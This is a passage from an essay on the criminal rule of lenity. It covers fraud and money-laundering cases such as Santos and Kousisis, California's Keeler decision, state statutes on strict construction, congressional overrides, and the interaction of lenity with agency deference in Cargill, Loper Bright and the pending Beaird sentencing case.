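The evidence against Snyder might have supported a bribery conviction anyway. The trial judge had found enough evidence for a jury to infer an agreement made in advance, and Jackson objected that the majority reversed the conviction without letting the court of appeals consider that possibility.

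### Kousisis and the limits of the trend

The government won the next fraud case, *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). A painting company and its manager had won two government contracts in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, as federal rules required. The promise was false, but the painting was satisfactory and there was no evidence that the government had lost money. The defendants argued that wire fraud requires an intent to cause an economic loss.

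All nine justices voted to uphold the convictions. The majority found no such requirement in the statute's "broad, generic language", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Review* (2025), and left any change in the law to Congress.

*McNally* left it to Congress to broaden the statute, whereas *Kousisis* leaves it to Congress to narrow it. The difference is defensible because the word "or" in *McNally* allowed two readings, while the defendants in *Kousisis* wanted an extra element that they could not tie to any particular words. They had also set out to obtain money, which is property under any definition. But this distinction may not protect future defendants much, since prosecutors can often describe the same conduct as a scheme to obtain money. Ciminelli, for example, had also used deceit to win a contract that paid him money.

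### Kahan's case for leaving crimes unfinished

Dan Kahan's *Lenity and Federal Common Law Crimes* (1994) questions whether courts should resist broad readings. Kahan answers the argument from legislative supremacy by pointing out that, in much of federal criminal law, Congress passes a general phrase, such as "scheme to defraud", and leaves the courts to develop its content case by case, much as they did with contract law. He thinks this arrangement is useful because legislators who agree that something is wrong can ban it without first settling every detail, and courts can respond to new kinds of dishonesty without waiting for a new statute. If courts enforced lenity strictly, Congress would have to spell everything out, so it would pass fewer criminal laws and leave more loopholes in them. On this view, the Court was right not to take the rule very seriously.

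The history of section 1346 supports Kahan's description. When the Court told Congress to speak more clearly, Congress responded with a phrase that mostly referred back to earlier judicial decisions. The Court still made law when it narrowed the statute, since Ginsburg had to decide which parts of the old case law would survive. Jackson's approach in *Snyder* is also close to the system Kahan described. She would have upheld a broad prohibition and let later cases decide which gifts are corrupt.

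The benefits of letting judges define a vague crime are harder to find. Lower courts developed the honest-services fraud doctrine for more than four decades before *McNally* and for another two after Congress revived it, but they still disagreed about its limits when Skilling's case reached the Supreme Court. Their decisions extended the crime to new conduct without showing that judges will eventually make a vague crime clear.

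Letting courts fill gaps in criminal statutes can also punish people under rules announced after they acted. Suppose the ferry legislature had banned "dangerous objects" and left courts to define the term. The first passenger with a pocketknife would go to prison under a rule that a judge announced after she had boarded. The Constitution bars Congress from passing criminal laws that apply to past conduct, but a court that fills a gap in a statute normally applies the result to the defendant before it. A supporter of Kahan could answer that people who take secret payments know they are doing wrong. That answer is persuasive for the Kentucky kickbacks, but less persuasive for the test in *Percoco*, which could have made criminals of lobbyists whom officials happened to trust.

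Prosecutors also influence how courts interpret these statutes, because they choose which defendants to charge and which theories to test, and courts can rule only on the theories brought before them.

Whether narrow readings do as much harm as Kahan feared depends on how easily Congress can respond. Congress reversed *McNally* in about a year and a half. It has also considered bills to restore the ban on self-dealing that Ginsburg removed, but had not passed one as of May 2020, when the Congressional Research Service updated its account. Kahan could count this as a loss, since the honest-services law no longer covers self-dealing by officials even though Congress never voted to permit it. One could reply, in the spirit of *Wiltberger*, that Congress had never clearly voted to punish it. State law does not always prohibit the conduct that a narrow reading of federal law excludes. Indiana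 has no general ban on gratuities to local officials, and although Portage had its own rules about gifts, it never charged Snyder with breaking them.

Kahan seems right that Congress often defines crimes incompletely, but that doesn't mean courts must finish defining them. If the power to define crimes belongs to Congress, as Marshall thought, then these incomplete definitions are a reason for lenity.

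### Whom the narrow readings help

A governor, a chief executive and a mayor are not typical criminal defendants, so readers may suspect that the Court is generous mainly to people like them. As a rough test, the table compares the kinds of statute in the forty-three cases Johnson studied with the crimes for which federal courts sentenced people between 2015 and 2022.

| Type of statute | Share of the Court's cases | Share of federal offenders | Narrow readings |
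|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 37.2% | 11.1% | 9 of 16 |
| White-collar | 27.9% | 10.9% | 8 of 12 |
| Immigration | 11.6% | 32.7% | 3 of 5 |
| Drugs | 7.0% | 29.8% | 3 of 3 |
| Other | 16.3% | 15.5% | 4 of 7 |

There are two possible biases here. The Court might hear too many white-collar cases, or it might decide the ones it hears too favourably.

The figures suggest the first much more than the second. White-collar statutes' share of the Court's cases was about two and a half times their share of offenders, while drug statutes' share was less than a quarter of theirs. But once the Court had agreed to hear a case, white-collar defendants did only slightly better than others, winning narrow readings in 67 percent of their cases compared with 61 percent (19 of 31) for the rest. One different result would have put them behind. Drug defendants won all three of their cases, but three is too few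 to show much.

A skewed docket may also have causes other than favouritism. Johnson suggests that white-collar laws are harder to write clearly because they regulate useful activities, such as business and politics, in which the line between acceptable and criminal conduct is thin. Most drug defendants have no comparable doubt to exploit, because a law against selling heroin, for example, is usually clear about what it covers. Firearms cases, in which few defendants are executives, are even more over-represented than white-collar ones, mostly because lower courts keep disagreeing about mandatory sentences like Wooden's. Johnson does not rule out that the justices find some subjects more interesting.

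The label "white-collar" is also a poor guide to a defendant's wealth or sophistication. It covers Yates, the fishing captain, who was represented by a federal public defender, and the losing defendant in another case, who stole cheques from the post and used them to buy goods at a discount store.

The type of lawyer a defendant had may be a better measure of advantage. Johnson defined specialists as lawyers from elite firms, law schools or non-profit groups with a Supreme Court practice. Specialists argued for 10 of the 12 white-collar defendants and 21 of the other 31. One firm, Jones Day, argued for McDonnell, Kelly and Percoco. The Court adopted a narrow reading in 21 of the 30 cases (70 percent) where a specialist argued for one, and in 5 of the 12 (42 percent) where another lawyer did.

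Part of that gap comes from timing. Narrow readings were most common in the last three terms of the study, when every defendant had a specialist, but the Court's membership had also changed by then. In the first seven terms, when both kinds of lawyer appeared, specialists won narrow readings in 11 of 19 cases, or 58 percent, which reduces the gap from 28 percentage points to 16. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance. Specialists may also choose cases they expect to win.

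Johnson, who has litigated before the Court, believes that many defendants without specialist lawyers had turned down offers of free help, but that two men charged under laws about sex offenders probably had not. Theirs were the only cases of the forty-three in which no outside group filed a supporting brief. One of the men still won, while the other, Lockhart, lost his argument over the phrase "involving a minor".

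## Santos and Keeler: how legislatures respond

Congress took about a year and a half to reverse *McNally* and less than a year to reverse *Santos*, one of the few modern cases in which justices openly relied on the rule of lenity. Lawyers call a statute that reverses a court's reading of an earlier statute an override. Overrides matter to the debate because defenders of lenity, including Gorsuch, say that a government unhappy with a narrow reading can ask the legislature for a clearer law, a defence that depends on how reliably legislatures respond.

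### Receipts or profits

Efrain Santos ran an illegal lottery in Indiana from the 1970s until 1994. His runners took bets in bars and restaurants, kept 15 to 25 percent as commission, and handed the rest to collectors, who brought it to Santos. He used some of this money to pay the collectors and the winners. The trial court sentenced him to five years for the gambling offences and seventeen and a half years for money laundering, which consisted of those payments.

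The federal money-laundering statute punishes certain transactions in the "proceeds" of crime, including those meant to keep the crime going. Congress had not defined "proceeds." If the word means receipts (all the money that comes in), Santos laundered money whenever he paid a winner. If it means profits (what remains after expenses), he did not, because prizes and wages are expenses.

In the Supreme Court's *United States v. Santos* (2008), Justice Scalia, writing for four justices on this point, found no reason in the text of the money-laundering statute to prefer either meaning of "proceeds", receipts or profits. Dictionaries give both meanings, Congress had used each definition in other criminal provisions, and every use of the word in the statute makes sense either way. Scalia wrote that "the tie must go to the defendant" and chose the profits reading because it is always better for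 defendants.

The government argued that its reading served the statute's purpose of punishing people who hide or reinvest dirty money. Scalia thought this circular, because if "proceeds" means profits, one could just as well say the purpose was to stop criminals from using the gains of one crime to pay for the next.

He also described what he and the parties called the merger problem. Almost every lottery pays its winners, so under the government's reading, almost everyone who runs an illegal lottery also launders money, and faces a second charge with a twenty-year maximum on top of one with a five-year maximum. A thief who used stolen money to pay for a rented getaway car would also be laundering money. Prosecutors could threaten the heavier charge to get a guilty plea to the lighter one.

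Justice Alito, dissenting for four, thought Scalia had turned to lenity too soon. He argued that when a dictionary offers two meanings, a court should ask what the word usually means in laws of the same kind. Fourteen states had defined "proceeds" in their money-laundering statutes, and all fourteen definitions covered receipts, as did those in a model act and a United Nations treaty. Alito saw a practical reason for this pattern, since a drug cartel that loses half a shipment may be running at a loss and still have a great deal of cash to hide. Scalia answered that most of these definitions were written after the federal statute of 1986 and showed that other lawmakers had noticed an ambiguity and fixed it. A judge who applied the grievous-ambiguity standard would probably have sided with Alito, because his evidence makes the receipts reading more than a guess.

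Justice John Paul Stevens cast the deciding vote for Santos on a theory that neither side had proposed. He thought "proceeds" meant receipts when the money came from selling drugs, because the legislative history supported that reading, and profits when it came from a stand-alone gambling business, because he could not believe that Congress wanted the merger result. Seven justices rejected the idea that one word in one provision could change its meaning with the crime. But because Stevens's vote had decided the case, lower courts had to work out which meaning applied to each of the more than 250 offences that can give rise to a laundering charge.

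### Eleven months later

The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Santos* dates the bill that reversed the decision to February 5, 2009. Six days later Rita Glavin, acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, testified for it before the Senate Judiciary Committee. She said that courts had read "proceeds" as gross receipts almost uniformly for more than twenty years (Glavin 2009, *Statement of Rita Glavin*). As an example of the change, she said that after *Santos* a court could treat a mortgage fraudster's kickback to a corrupt appraiser as an expense of the fraud, which would prevent prosecutors from charging it as laundering. The department wanted the definition changed and attached suggestions for strengthening the bill's wording.

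The *Fraud Enforcement and Recovery Act of 2009* became law on May 20, 2009, less than a year after *Santos*. It defines proceeds as any property obtained through unlawful activity, "including the gross receipts of such activity".

Congress also addressed the merger problem, though less forcefully. The Act states the "sense of the Congress" that prosecutors should get a senior official's approval before combining a laundering charge with another charge based on nearly the same conduct. That statement is an opinion and is not binding. The Act also required the Attorney General to report on such cases for five years. The United States Attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for the district where the case arises, is one of the officials who may give approval. Someone who runs a lottery like Santos's today can therefore face the laundering charge if that prosecutor agrees.

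Santos himself kept his victory because Congress cannot make a criminal law harsher for acts already committed. For later acts, Congress replaced the lenient reading with the harsher one in less than a year. Under the theory of legislative supremacy, this was still a gain, because elected members had voted publicly for the harsher meaning.

### Why rule against the side that can lobby

Scalia argued in *Santos* that lenity leaves the government to ask Congress for a clearer law, and that the government is better placed than defendants to get one. Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, had developed this idea into a general theory six years earlier.

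Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, asks why many canons lead courts away from the reading the legislature would most likely prefer, when a court that wants to serve the legislature should presumably choose that reading. Lenity is an obvious example, since leniency toward criminals wins few votes. Thumma notes that Elhauge accepts this and even grants that a court guessing at legislators' wishes might end up with a "rule of severity".

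His solution is that some canons serve to draw out a legislative preference that the court cannot reliably guess. If a court reads a criminal statute more broadly than the legislature would have wanted, the mistake will probably last, because people who face prosecution have little influence in the legislature. If the court reads it too narrowly, prosecutors will complain and the legislature will probably correct it. Reading such statutes narrowly can therefore leave fewer errors in the end, even if it produces more at first.

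The case for lenity depends heavily on how often legislatures correct courts' mistakes. In the ferry case, the judge was 70 percent sure that the statute banned every knife. In a hundred such cases, courts that always adopt the broad reading get thirty wrong, and if the legislature corrects 5 percent of those, 28.5 mistakes remain. Courts that always adopt the narrow reading get seventy wrong. If the legislature corrects 60 percent of those, 28 remain, and lenity does very slightly better. If it corrects only 30 percent, 49 remain, and lenity does much worse.

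The break-even point rises quickly with the judge's confidence in the broad reading. With the same 5 percent correction rate for mistaken broad readings, a judge who is 52 percent sure of the broad reading needs the legislature to correct only about one in eight mistaken narrow ones. A judge who is 90 percent sure needs it to correct nearly nine in ten. Elhauge's argument is therefore strong when the two readings are nearly tied but weakens as the judge becomes surer of the broad one, so it only partly supports Gorsuch's position that lenity should apply whenever a reasonable doubt remains.

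Elhauge's theory includes this limit. He thinks courts should choose a preference-eliciting rule over their own weak guess about what legislators want only when the rule is sufficiently more likely to provoke a legislative response. He also believes courts mostly do this already, and that this explains why they seem to apply such canons inconsistently.

### How often Congress reverses the Court

The main evidence comes from Christiansen and Eskridge's *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (2014). They searched committee reports and the later citation history of Supreme Court decisions, and found 286 overrides of 275 decisions. They counted a statute as an override if it reversed the Court's holding or would have changed the result of that case or later ones.

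Krishnakumar found 296 Supreme Court cases on statutes in about six and a half years, or about 45 a year. At that rate, the Court would have decided roughly 2,000 between 1967 and 2011. It heard more cases a year in the earlier decades, so Congress overrode at most about 13 percent of them. Elhauge's argument depends instead on the share of *unwanted* narrow readings that Congress reverses. Nobody can measure that directly, because Congress may leave a decision alone when it agrees with it, is too busy, or has not noticed it.

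The data are more informative about whom overrides help. Criminal law ranked fifth of thirty subjects in the number of overrides. The Justice Department or another federal agency was noticeably involved in 70 percent of the overrides, and its view prevailed in three-quarters of those. Christiansen and Eskridge listed prosecutors among the groups Congress often served and found very few overrides that helped prisoners or the poor. For example, a 1996 antiterrorism law overrode fourteen decisions, many of them about prisoners' challenges to their convictions. Most of the fourteen had already made such challenges difficult, and Congress made them harder.

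Half of all overrides came within 4.64 years of the decision. For overrides meant mainly to correct what Congress called a bad interpretation, the median was just under two and a half years. Congress overrode both *Santos* and *McNally* sooner than that.

Congress amended one gun statute much sooner after prosecutors lost a case than after a defendant did. In *Bailey v. United States* (1995), the Court held that a drug dealer does not "use" a gun merely by keeping it nearby. Just under three years later, in 1998, Congress amended the statute to cover possessing a gun in furtherance of the crime. In *Deal v. United States* (1993), the Court ruled against a man convicted of six bank robberies. It held that the much longer minimum for a "second or subsequent conviction" applied to further counts in the same trial, which gave him 105 years. Congress ended that practice for first offenders in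 2018, twenty-five years after the decision, in the change that the defendants in *Hewitt* later relied on.

One pair proves little, and opinion about long sentences had shifted by 2018. But the pair fits the wider pattern, which supports the half of Elhauge's argument that says broad readings tend to stay in place.

Christiansen and Eskridge count 104 congressional overrides of Supreme Court decisions in the 1990s and 28 in the 2000s, and the median delay rose from 4.7 years to 7.8. According to a post on the Election Law Blog, Richard Hasen, an election-law scholar who published a rival count in 2013, blamed party polarisation for the decline and thought it had also made the remaining overrides more partisan. Christiansen and Eskridge found this explanation incomplete, since the parties were already far apart in the 1990s, when overrides peaked. They give more weight to a change in Congress's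 agenda after 2001, when it turned to terrorism, taxes and trade, where the Court had decided little that needed reversing. According to SCOTUSblog, the main disagreement is over whether the decline will last. Christiansen and Eskridge expected overrides to recover in time.

If Congress stopped responding to narrow rulings altogether, Elhauge's argument would fail, and the rule would have to rest on fair notice and legislative supremacy alone. Congress has already been partly silent, taking no action on undisclosed self-dealing in the ten years after *Skilling*.

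Christiansen and Eskridge nevertheless reach a conclusion close to Elhauge's. They propose that courts resolve close cases on any kind of statute in favour of whichever side is poorly represented in the legislature, and they cite lenity as an existing rule that invites overrides. Their version works even if Congress rarely responds, as long as one side is much more likely than the other to get a response, which their data show.

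It is also unclear whose preference an override reveals. Christiansen and Eskridge describe how federal agencies, above all the Justice Department, bring decisions to Congress's attention, help draft the overrides and lobby for them. The new definition of "proceeds" was a few lines in a mortgage fraud bill that Congress passed during a financial crisis. Members who voted for the bill had no particular reason to think about lotteries like the one Santos ran. The vote was public and the words are clear, which is an improvement on 1986, but the result probably does not reflect Congress's considered view of what Santos did.

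### A killing that the murder statute did not cover

State legislatures can act even faster. In February 1969, Robert Keeler blocked his wife's car on a mountain road in Amador County, California. They were divorcing, and she was far along in a pregnancy by another man. Keeler said he was going to "stomp it out of" her and kneed her in the abdomen. Doctors delivered the fetus stillborn, with a fractured skull. Medical evidence indicated that it had been viable, meaning able to survive outside the womb.

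Prosecutors charged Keeler with assaulting and injuring his wife and with murder, which California defined as the unlawful killing of "a human being" with malice. He asked the state's highest court to stop the murder prosecution. The case was a hard test for strict construction because California's Penal Code has provided since 1872 that the rule does not apply to the code.

In *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970), the California Supreme Court ruled 5–2 for Keeler. Justice Stanley Mosk traced the definition of murder to an 1850 statute. Under a common-law rule that was already centuries old by then, only a child born alive could be a homicide victim, and Mosk presumed that legislators who used the common law's language meant to keep its rule. He acknowledged that the code required its provisions to be read by their fair import, but wrote that courts still could not create an offence by enlarging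 a statute. He added that a defendant is entitled to the benefit of every reasonable doubt about what a criminal statute means, and quoted Marshall's warning in *Wiltberger* about acts "of equal atrocity".

Mosk's second ground was constitutional due process, which forbids punishing someone under a rule he could not have foreseen. No earlier California decision had treated the killing of a fetus as murder, so even if the court now adopted the broader reading, it could not apply that reading to Keeler.

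Justice Louis Burke dissented, joined by Justice Raymond Sullivan. He thought the majority had violated the Penal Code, which required a reading that would promote justice, and he asked what justice there was in leaving out a child who could have lived. He did not accept that the meaning of "human being" had stopped developing in 1850, since medicine had changed what a viable fetus could survive. He also doubted that Keeler could claim a lack of notice.

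The legislature amended the statute later that year. Murder in California now includes killing "a human being, or a fetus", with exceptions for lawful abortion and for acts the mother consents to. The amendment does not mention viability, so it went further than the prosecutors had asked in Keeler's case. In 1994 the state's highest court held that killing a fetus too young to survive could also be murder, but it declined to apply that reading to the defendant in that case.

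The exceptions are the best argument for Mosk's decision. California had liberalised its abortion law in 1967. If the court had declared a viable fetus a human being, it would have raised the question of when a doctor who performed an abortion was committing murder, which it had no good way to answer in a case about an assault. The legislature could settle both questions together.

Burke still had a point about the code. Either Mosk's argument from history or his constitutional ground could have justified the result without strict construction. By adding that every reasonable doubt favours the defendant, Mosk restored much of a rule that the legislature had abolished ninety-eight years earlier.

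### Abolishing the rule

Legislatures began to resist strict construction early. Thumma, an Arizona appeals judge, finds an 1802 Virginia statute that required courts to read the gambling laws generously, and an 1838 Arkansas statute that required the same for laws in general. Much of the pressure came from the commissioners who drafted criminal codes for new states and revised them for old ones. According to Hall's 1935 history, they feared that their work would be "more or less undone by judges applying the old rules".

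In 1864, Oregon enacted the statute that became the model for later ones. It provided that strict construction "has no application" to the criminal code, and that courts should read the code "according to the fair import of their terms", with a view to its objects and to justice. By the early 1900s, ten states or territories, most of them in the West, had nearly identical provisions. Four more states followed in the twentieth century and two repealed theirs, so twelve have one today. Congress has never passed such a general statute for federal crimes.

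The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws, took a similar position in its Model Penal Code of 1962. Section 1.02(3) requires courts to follow the fair import of the words and, where the words allow more than one reading, to choose the one that best serves the code's general purposes and the particular purpose of the provision. The drafters thought strict construction "unduly emphasized only one aspect of the problem". The code still accounts for that aspect, because fair warning is among the general purposes courts must consider.

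The fair-import rule therefore differs from a rule of severity. In the ferry case, a judge applying it would ask what the ban was for. If the committee report showed that legislators wanted no knives aboard after a stabbing, the passenger with the pocketknife would very likely lose. If there were no report, the judge would weigh safety against the fact that an ordinary passenger could easily read the law as allowing small knives, and might well acquit her. The rule is harder to apply when these considerations balance, because the judge has to keep weighing them, whereas under lenity the passenger would win.

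### Whether judges obey

Thumma examined how courts in the dozen states use these statutes. Some courts relied on the statute to decide a case, and others cited it to explain why decisions from states without one were no guide. A few tried to reconcile the statute with lenity, or worried that it might violate due process or the separation of powers. Far more often, courts mentioned it without analysis, or ignored it and construed the crime strictly. Thumma finds it curious that these laws have had so little effect, since they govern how to read every crime in the code, some are more than 150 years old, and state courts receive nearly twenty million new criminal cases a year.

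He argues that judges should apply the statutes as written. A legislature with the power to define crimes may also tell courts how to read the definitions, and no court has held one of these statutes unconstitutional. He thinks attempts to combine the statutes with lenity fail, because a court cannot construe a law strictly while obeying a command not to. He thinks a judge who disagrees, or who believes that the Constitution requires lenity, should say so and give reasons.

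The last demand is hard to reject, whether or not one supports lenity. Legislative supremacy is the stronger of the rule's two main justifications, and it conflicts with judges disregarding a statute. Fair notice is also a weak reason for them to do so. Thumma quotes a commentator who argued that a lenity rule applied unpredictably may give people no better notice than no rule at all, and a Californian who looked up the Penal Code in 1969 would have learned that strict construction no longer applied.

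The judges' best reply, which draws on Price's account of lenity, is that abolishing strict construction lets legislators leave defining crimes to the courts. That objection has some force against the old instructions to read penal laws "liberally", but less against the fair-import rule, which ties a court to the meaning of the words. *Keeler*'s constitutional ground already protects defendants from the worst result, a broad reading that nobody could have foreseen.

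### Enacting the rule

Some legislatures have instead written lenity into law. Florida and Ohio did so in their criminal codes, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, reports that courts there have applied the provisions "unenthusiastically, if at all". Judges have thus treated commands to use lenity much as they have treated commands to abandon it. Both kinds of statute try to control how judges read a whole code, and a judge can avoid either by finding the text clear. The amendments that followed *Santos* and *Keeler* left judges much less room to do this because they changed the wording of a particular crime.

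Texas has both kinds of law. Its Penal Code still contains a version of Oregon's provision, although Texas courts continued to apply lenity in practice. In June 2015 the legislature passed a law on crimes defined outside the Penal Code, which include many regulatory offences. It requires courts to construe such a crime, or its penalty, in the defendant's favour if the text allows "more than one objectively reasonable interpretation". Opponents said the law was unnecessary, because courts already used the rule, and could cause confusion in white-collar cases.

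The Heritage Foundation expects the Texas wording to work better than Florida's or Ohio's because it is more explicit. The foundation also argues that once a statute requires lenity, courts should turn to it directly after the text, since an ordinary person can be expected to read the law but not the record of how it was passed. Scalia took a similar approach in *Santos*.

In *The Law of Lenity*, Wilson (2021) proposes that Congress enact the rule for federal courts, arguing that ambiguous laws let officials single out groups they dislike. A federal statute that copied Texas's wording would settle the dispute between Gorsuch and Kavanaugh largely in Gorsuch's favour, because it would apply whenever a second reasonable reading exists, no matter how much stronger the first one is. Under it, the ferry passenger would go free even if the judge were 70 percent sure that the law banned her knife.

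## Cargill and Beaird: lenity against agency interpretation

Federal judges used to have two rules for ambiguous statutes. In a criminal case, lenity favoured the defendant's reading. But if a government agency administered the statute, judges had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if they would have read the words differently. This deference came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about air pollution.

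The two rules conflict when the same words carry both civil and criminal penalties, as they do in many laws on guns, wildlife and securities. Suppose the ferry statute imposes a $500 civil fine as well as up to a year in prison, and the safety agency that administers it issues a rule that the statute covers knives of any length. A court hearing a case about the fine would have deferred to the agency under *Chevron*, while a court hearing a prosecution would have applied lenity and freed the passenger with the six-centimetre pocketknife. The same sentence would then have two meanings unless one rule took priority over the other.

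### One text in two kinds of case

In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co.* (1992), the Supreme Court relied on lenity to rule, five to four, for a company that sold a pistol with a kit for converting it into a rifle. A buyer could use the kit to build a lawful long-barrelled rifle, but could also attach the shoulder stock and leave the short barrel on. Federal law then taxed the making of a short-barrelled rifle at $200, and making one without paying the tax was a crime. The company paid the tax and sued for a refund, arguing that packing the parts together did not count as "making" such a rifle. Justice Souter, writing for three justices, applied lenity even though the case was a tax dispute, because the same definition determines who commits a crime. Justices Scalia and Thomas also relied on lenity, but found the ambiguity in different words in the statute.

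In *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), by contrast, the Court deferred to the agency. The Endangered Species Act forbids harming a protected animal, and the Interior Department had defined "harm" to include destroying habitat in a way that kills or injures wildlife. Landowners and loggers argued that lenity ruled out this broad reading because knowing violations are crimes. The Court rejected that argument in a footnote. It distinguished *Thompson/Center* because that case had involved no regulation, and pointed out that the Interior Department's regulation had given fair warning for two decades.

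In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), the Court returned to the earlier approach without mentioning *Sweet Home*. The government wanted to deport a man for a "crime of violence" after he injured people while driving drunk. The justices unanimously held that the term did not cover an accident. The criminal code also uses the term to define other offences, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist added that a court must read a statute the same way in civil and criminal cases, so lenity would apply to both.

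Scalia explained the consequence in a statement on *Whitman v. United States* (2014), an insider-trading case that the Court declined to hear. If a statute has one meaning and courts defer to the agency's reading of it, the agency can create crimes by resolving ambiguities. He accepted that Congress may make it a crime to violate a regulation, but he thought it "quite a different matter" for courts to presume that Congress had let an agency decide what an unclear criminal statute means. He would have applied lenity in both civil and criminal cases and given the *Sweet Home* footnote little weight.

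Scalia's rule was consistent, but it would have ended deference in many of the cases *Chevron* covered, because much federal regulation carries a criminal penalty for deliberate violations. The footnote also had a point about notice, since a published regulation usually warns people better than an ambiguous statute does, as the sign at the ferry gangway would. The stronger objection to deference is legislative supremacy, because the agency is not Congress.

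### Bump stocks

A semi-automatic rifle fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. A bump stock replaces the rifle's ordinary stock and lets the rifle slide back and forth. The recoil from each shot pushes the rifle away from the shooter's finger, and steady forward pressure from the other hand pushes it back, so the trigger bumps against the finger and the rifle fires again. This lets the rifle fire nearly as fast as some machine guns.

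Federal law bans almost all private possession of machine guns, and a violation carries up to ten years in prison. It defines them as weapons that fire more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". In a series of letters over about a decade, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) told manufacturers that ordinary bump stocks did not meet this definition. In October 2017 a gunman using bump stocks killed dozens of people at a concert in Las Vegas. In December 2018 the ATF reversed itself and gave owners ninety days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in.

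Because the agency gave that warning, owners had little basis to complain about fair notice. They objected instead that something lawful had become a serious crime without any change to the statute.

The lower courts disagreed about whether to defer to the ATF's reading of the statute. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit refused to block the rule and deferred to the ATF under *Chevron*, even though the government had told the court that it did not want deference. The Tenth Circuit did the same in 2020. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit held that courts should not defer to an agency's reading of a criminal statute. It found the statute ambiguous and applied lenity against the ATF.

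Michael Cargill, a gun-shop owner in Texas, surrendered two bump stocks and sued to get them back. In January 2023 all sixteen active judges of the Fifth Circuit decided his case, and thirteen ruled for him. Eight thought the statute clearly excluded bump stocks. Twelve agreed that if it was ambiguous, lenity led to the same result. The majority refused to defer to the agency because the government had not asked for deference, the statute imposed criminal penalties, and the agency had contradicted its earlier position.

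The Federalist Society's *Discussing Garland v. Cargill* lists the role of lenity and *Chevron* among the questions the case raised. The Supreme Court answered neither when it ruled 6–3 for Cargill in June 2024. Justice Thomas's opinion relied on the mechanics of the trigger. He read "function" as the movement that releases the hammer, which must happen again before every shot. He also thought the rifle did not fire "automatically", because the shooter has to keep pushing it forward. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Jackson, thought a "single function of the trigger" meant a single pull by the shooter, after which the rifle keeps firing as long as he holds his position.

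*Cargill* therefore belongs with *Yates* and *Fischer*, where the Court also read a statute narrowly without relying on lenity. Justice Alito wrote in a concurrence that the Congress that enacted the definition would probably have wanted it to cover bump stocks, but that the text did not cover them and Congress could amend it. Marshall reasoned similarly in *Wiltberger* about a statute that covered the high seas but not a river.

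### What Loper Bright ended

Two weeks later the Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which arose from a rule that made herring fishermen pay for government observers on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts must use their own judgment to find the "single, best" meaning of a statute. He wrote that ambiguity "has always evaded meaningful definition" and thought courts could not use it to decide when an agency's reading prevails.

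This removed most of the conflict over statutes with civil and criminal uses, but defendants can still lose. A judge who is 70 percent sure that the ferry agency has read the knife statute correctly can now adopt the agency's reading as her own. Whether lenity then protects the passenger depends on how much doubt the rule requires. Roberts's reasoning might even count against lenity, because lenity also depends on a finding of ambiguity. Kavanaugh had made a similar complaint in *Wooden*.

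*Loper Bright* left some kinds of deference in place. Courts may still give weight to an agency's reasoning if they find it persuasive, and Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*, including *Sweet Home*, remain precedents. The Court also did not overrule *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), under which courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations.

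### A seventeen-round magazine

That remaining kind of deference matters in criminal cases because of the United States Sentencing Commission, a body within the judicial branch that writes guidelines recommending a sentencing range, in months, for each federal offender. Judges had to follow the ranges until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, and they must still calculate the range correctly and consider it. The Commission also publishes commentary on the guidelines, including definitions of their terms.

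In October 2022 a police officer in Dallas saw Kendrick Beaird point a gun at someone outside an abandoned restaurant. Beaird, whose felony convictions barred him from having a gun, pleaded guilty to unlawful possession. The sentencing guidelines recommend more time if the gun can accept a "large capacity magazine", which the commentary defines as one that can hold more than fifteen rounds. Beaird's could hold seventeen. *Brief for Petitioner* (Robertson, Fahsel and colleagues, 2026) says it was empty and was the standard magazine for a very popular pistol. The commentary's definition raised his recommended range from 51–63 months to 63–78 months. He received 72 months, nine more than the top of the lower range.

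The trial judge considered himself bound by the commentary because of *Stinson v. United States* (1993), in which the Court held that commentary controls unless it is inconsistent with the guideline or a "plainly erroneous" reading of it. The Court took this test from cases about agencies' readings of their own regulations. *Kisor* later tightened the test for agencies. A court must now use all the ordinary tools of interpretation first, and may defer only if the regulation is still "genuinely ambiguous", the agency's reading is reasonable, and the reading reflects the agency's official position, expertise and considered judgment.

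Appeals courts then split over whether *Kisor* had changed *Stinson* as well. Robertson and colleagues, who represent Beaird, cite four that thought it had and five that did not. The Fourth Circuit has decisions on both sides. The Fifth Circuit, which heard Beaird's appeal, held that commentary can control even when the guideline is unambiguous.

On April 20, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether *Stinson* still states the right rule. In *Brief for the United States Supporting Vacatur*, Sauer, Duva and colleagues asked the Court to set aside the appeals court's judgment and apply *Kisor*, though they expected that courts would still often defer and that Beaird would probably get the same sentence. The trial judge had said on the record that he would have imposed 72 months even if the range was wrong. Since both parties opposed the Fifth Circuit's approach, the Court appointed Anthony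 Dick to defend *Stinson*.

### The defence of the commentary

In *Brief of Court-Appointed Amicus Curiae Anthony J. Dick*, Dick, Aboutorabi and Grandpre mainly argue that Congress expressly gave the Commission power to issue "policy statements regarding application of the guidelines". They regard commentary as a policy statement under another name. If so, courts do not have to presume what Congress wanted. That presumption was the weakness of *Chevron* and remains the weakness of *Kisor*.

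Robertson and colleagues reply that the statute lists guidelines and policy statements but does not authorise commentary. New guidelines also require public notice and comment, and Congress has 180 days to reject them. The Commission can change commentary without either step. If commentary binds courts, the Commission could adopt a vague guideline and fill in the harsh details later through commentary.

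Dick and colleagues answer this better with a narrower argument. The Commission proposed the magazine guideline and its fifteen-round definition together in 2006, took public comment on both, and sent both to Congress. The guideline has never existed without the definition, so a court that reads "large" without it ignores part of what Congress reviewed. On this view, lenity hardly applies, because the text as a whole is clear. The argument would not protect commentary that skipped those steps, but Dick and colleagues say that very little commentary has skipped them.

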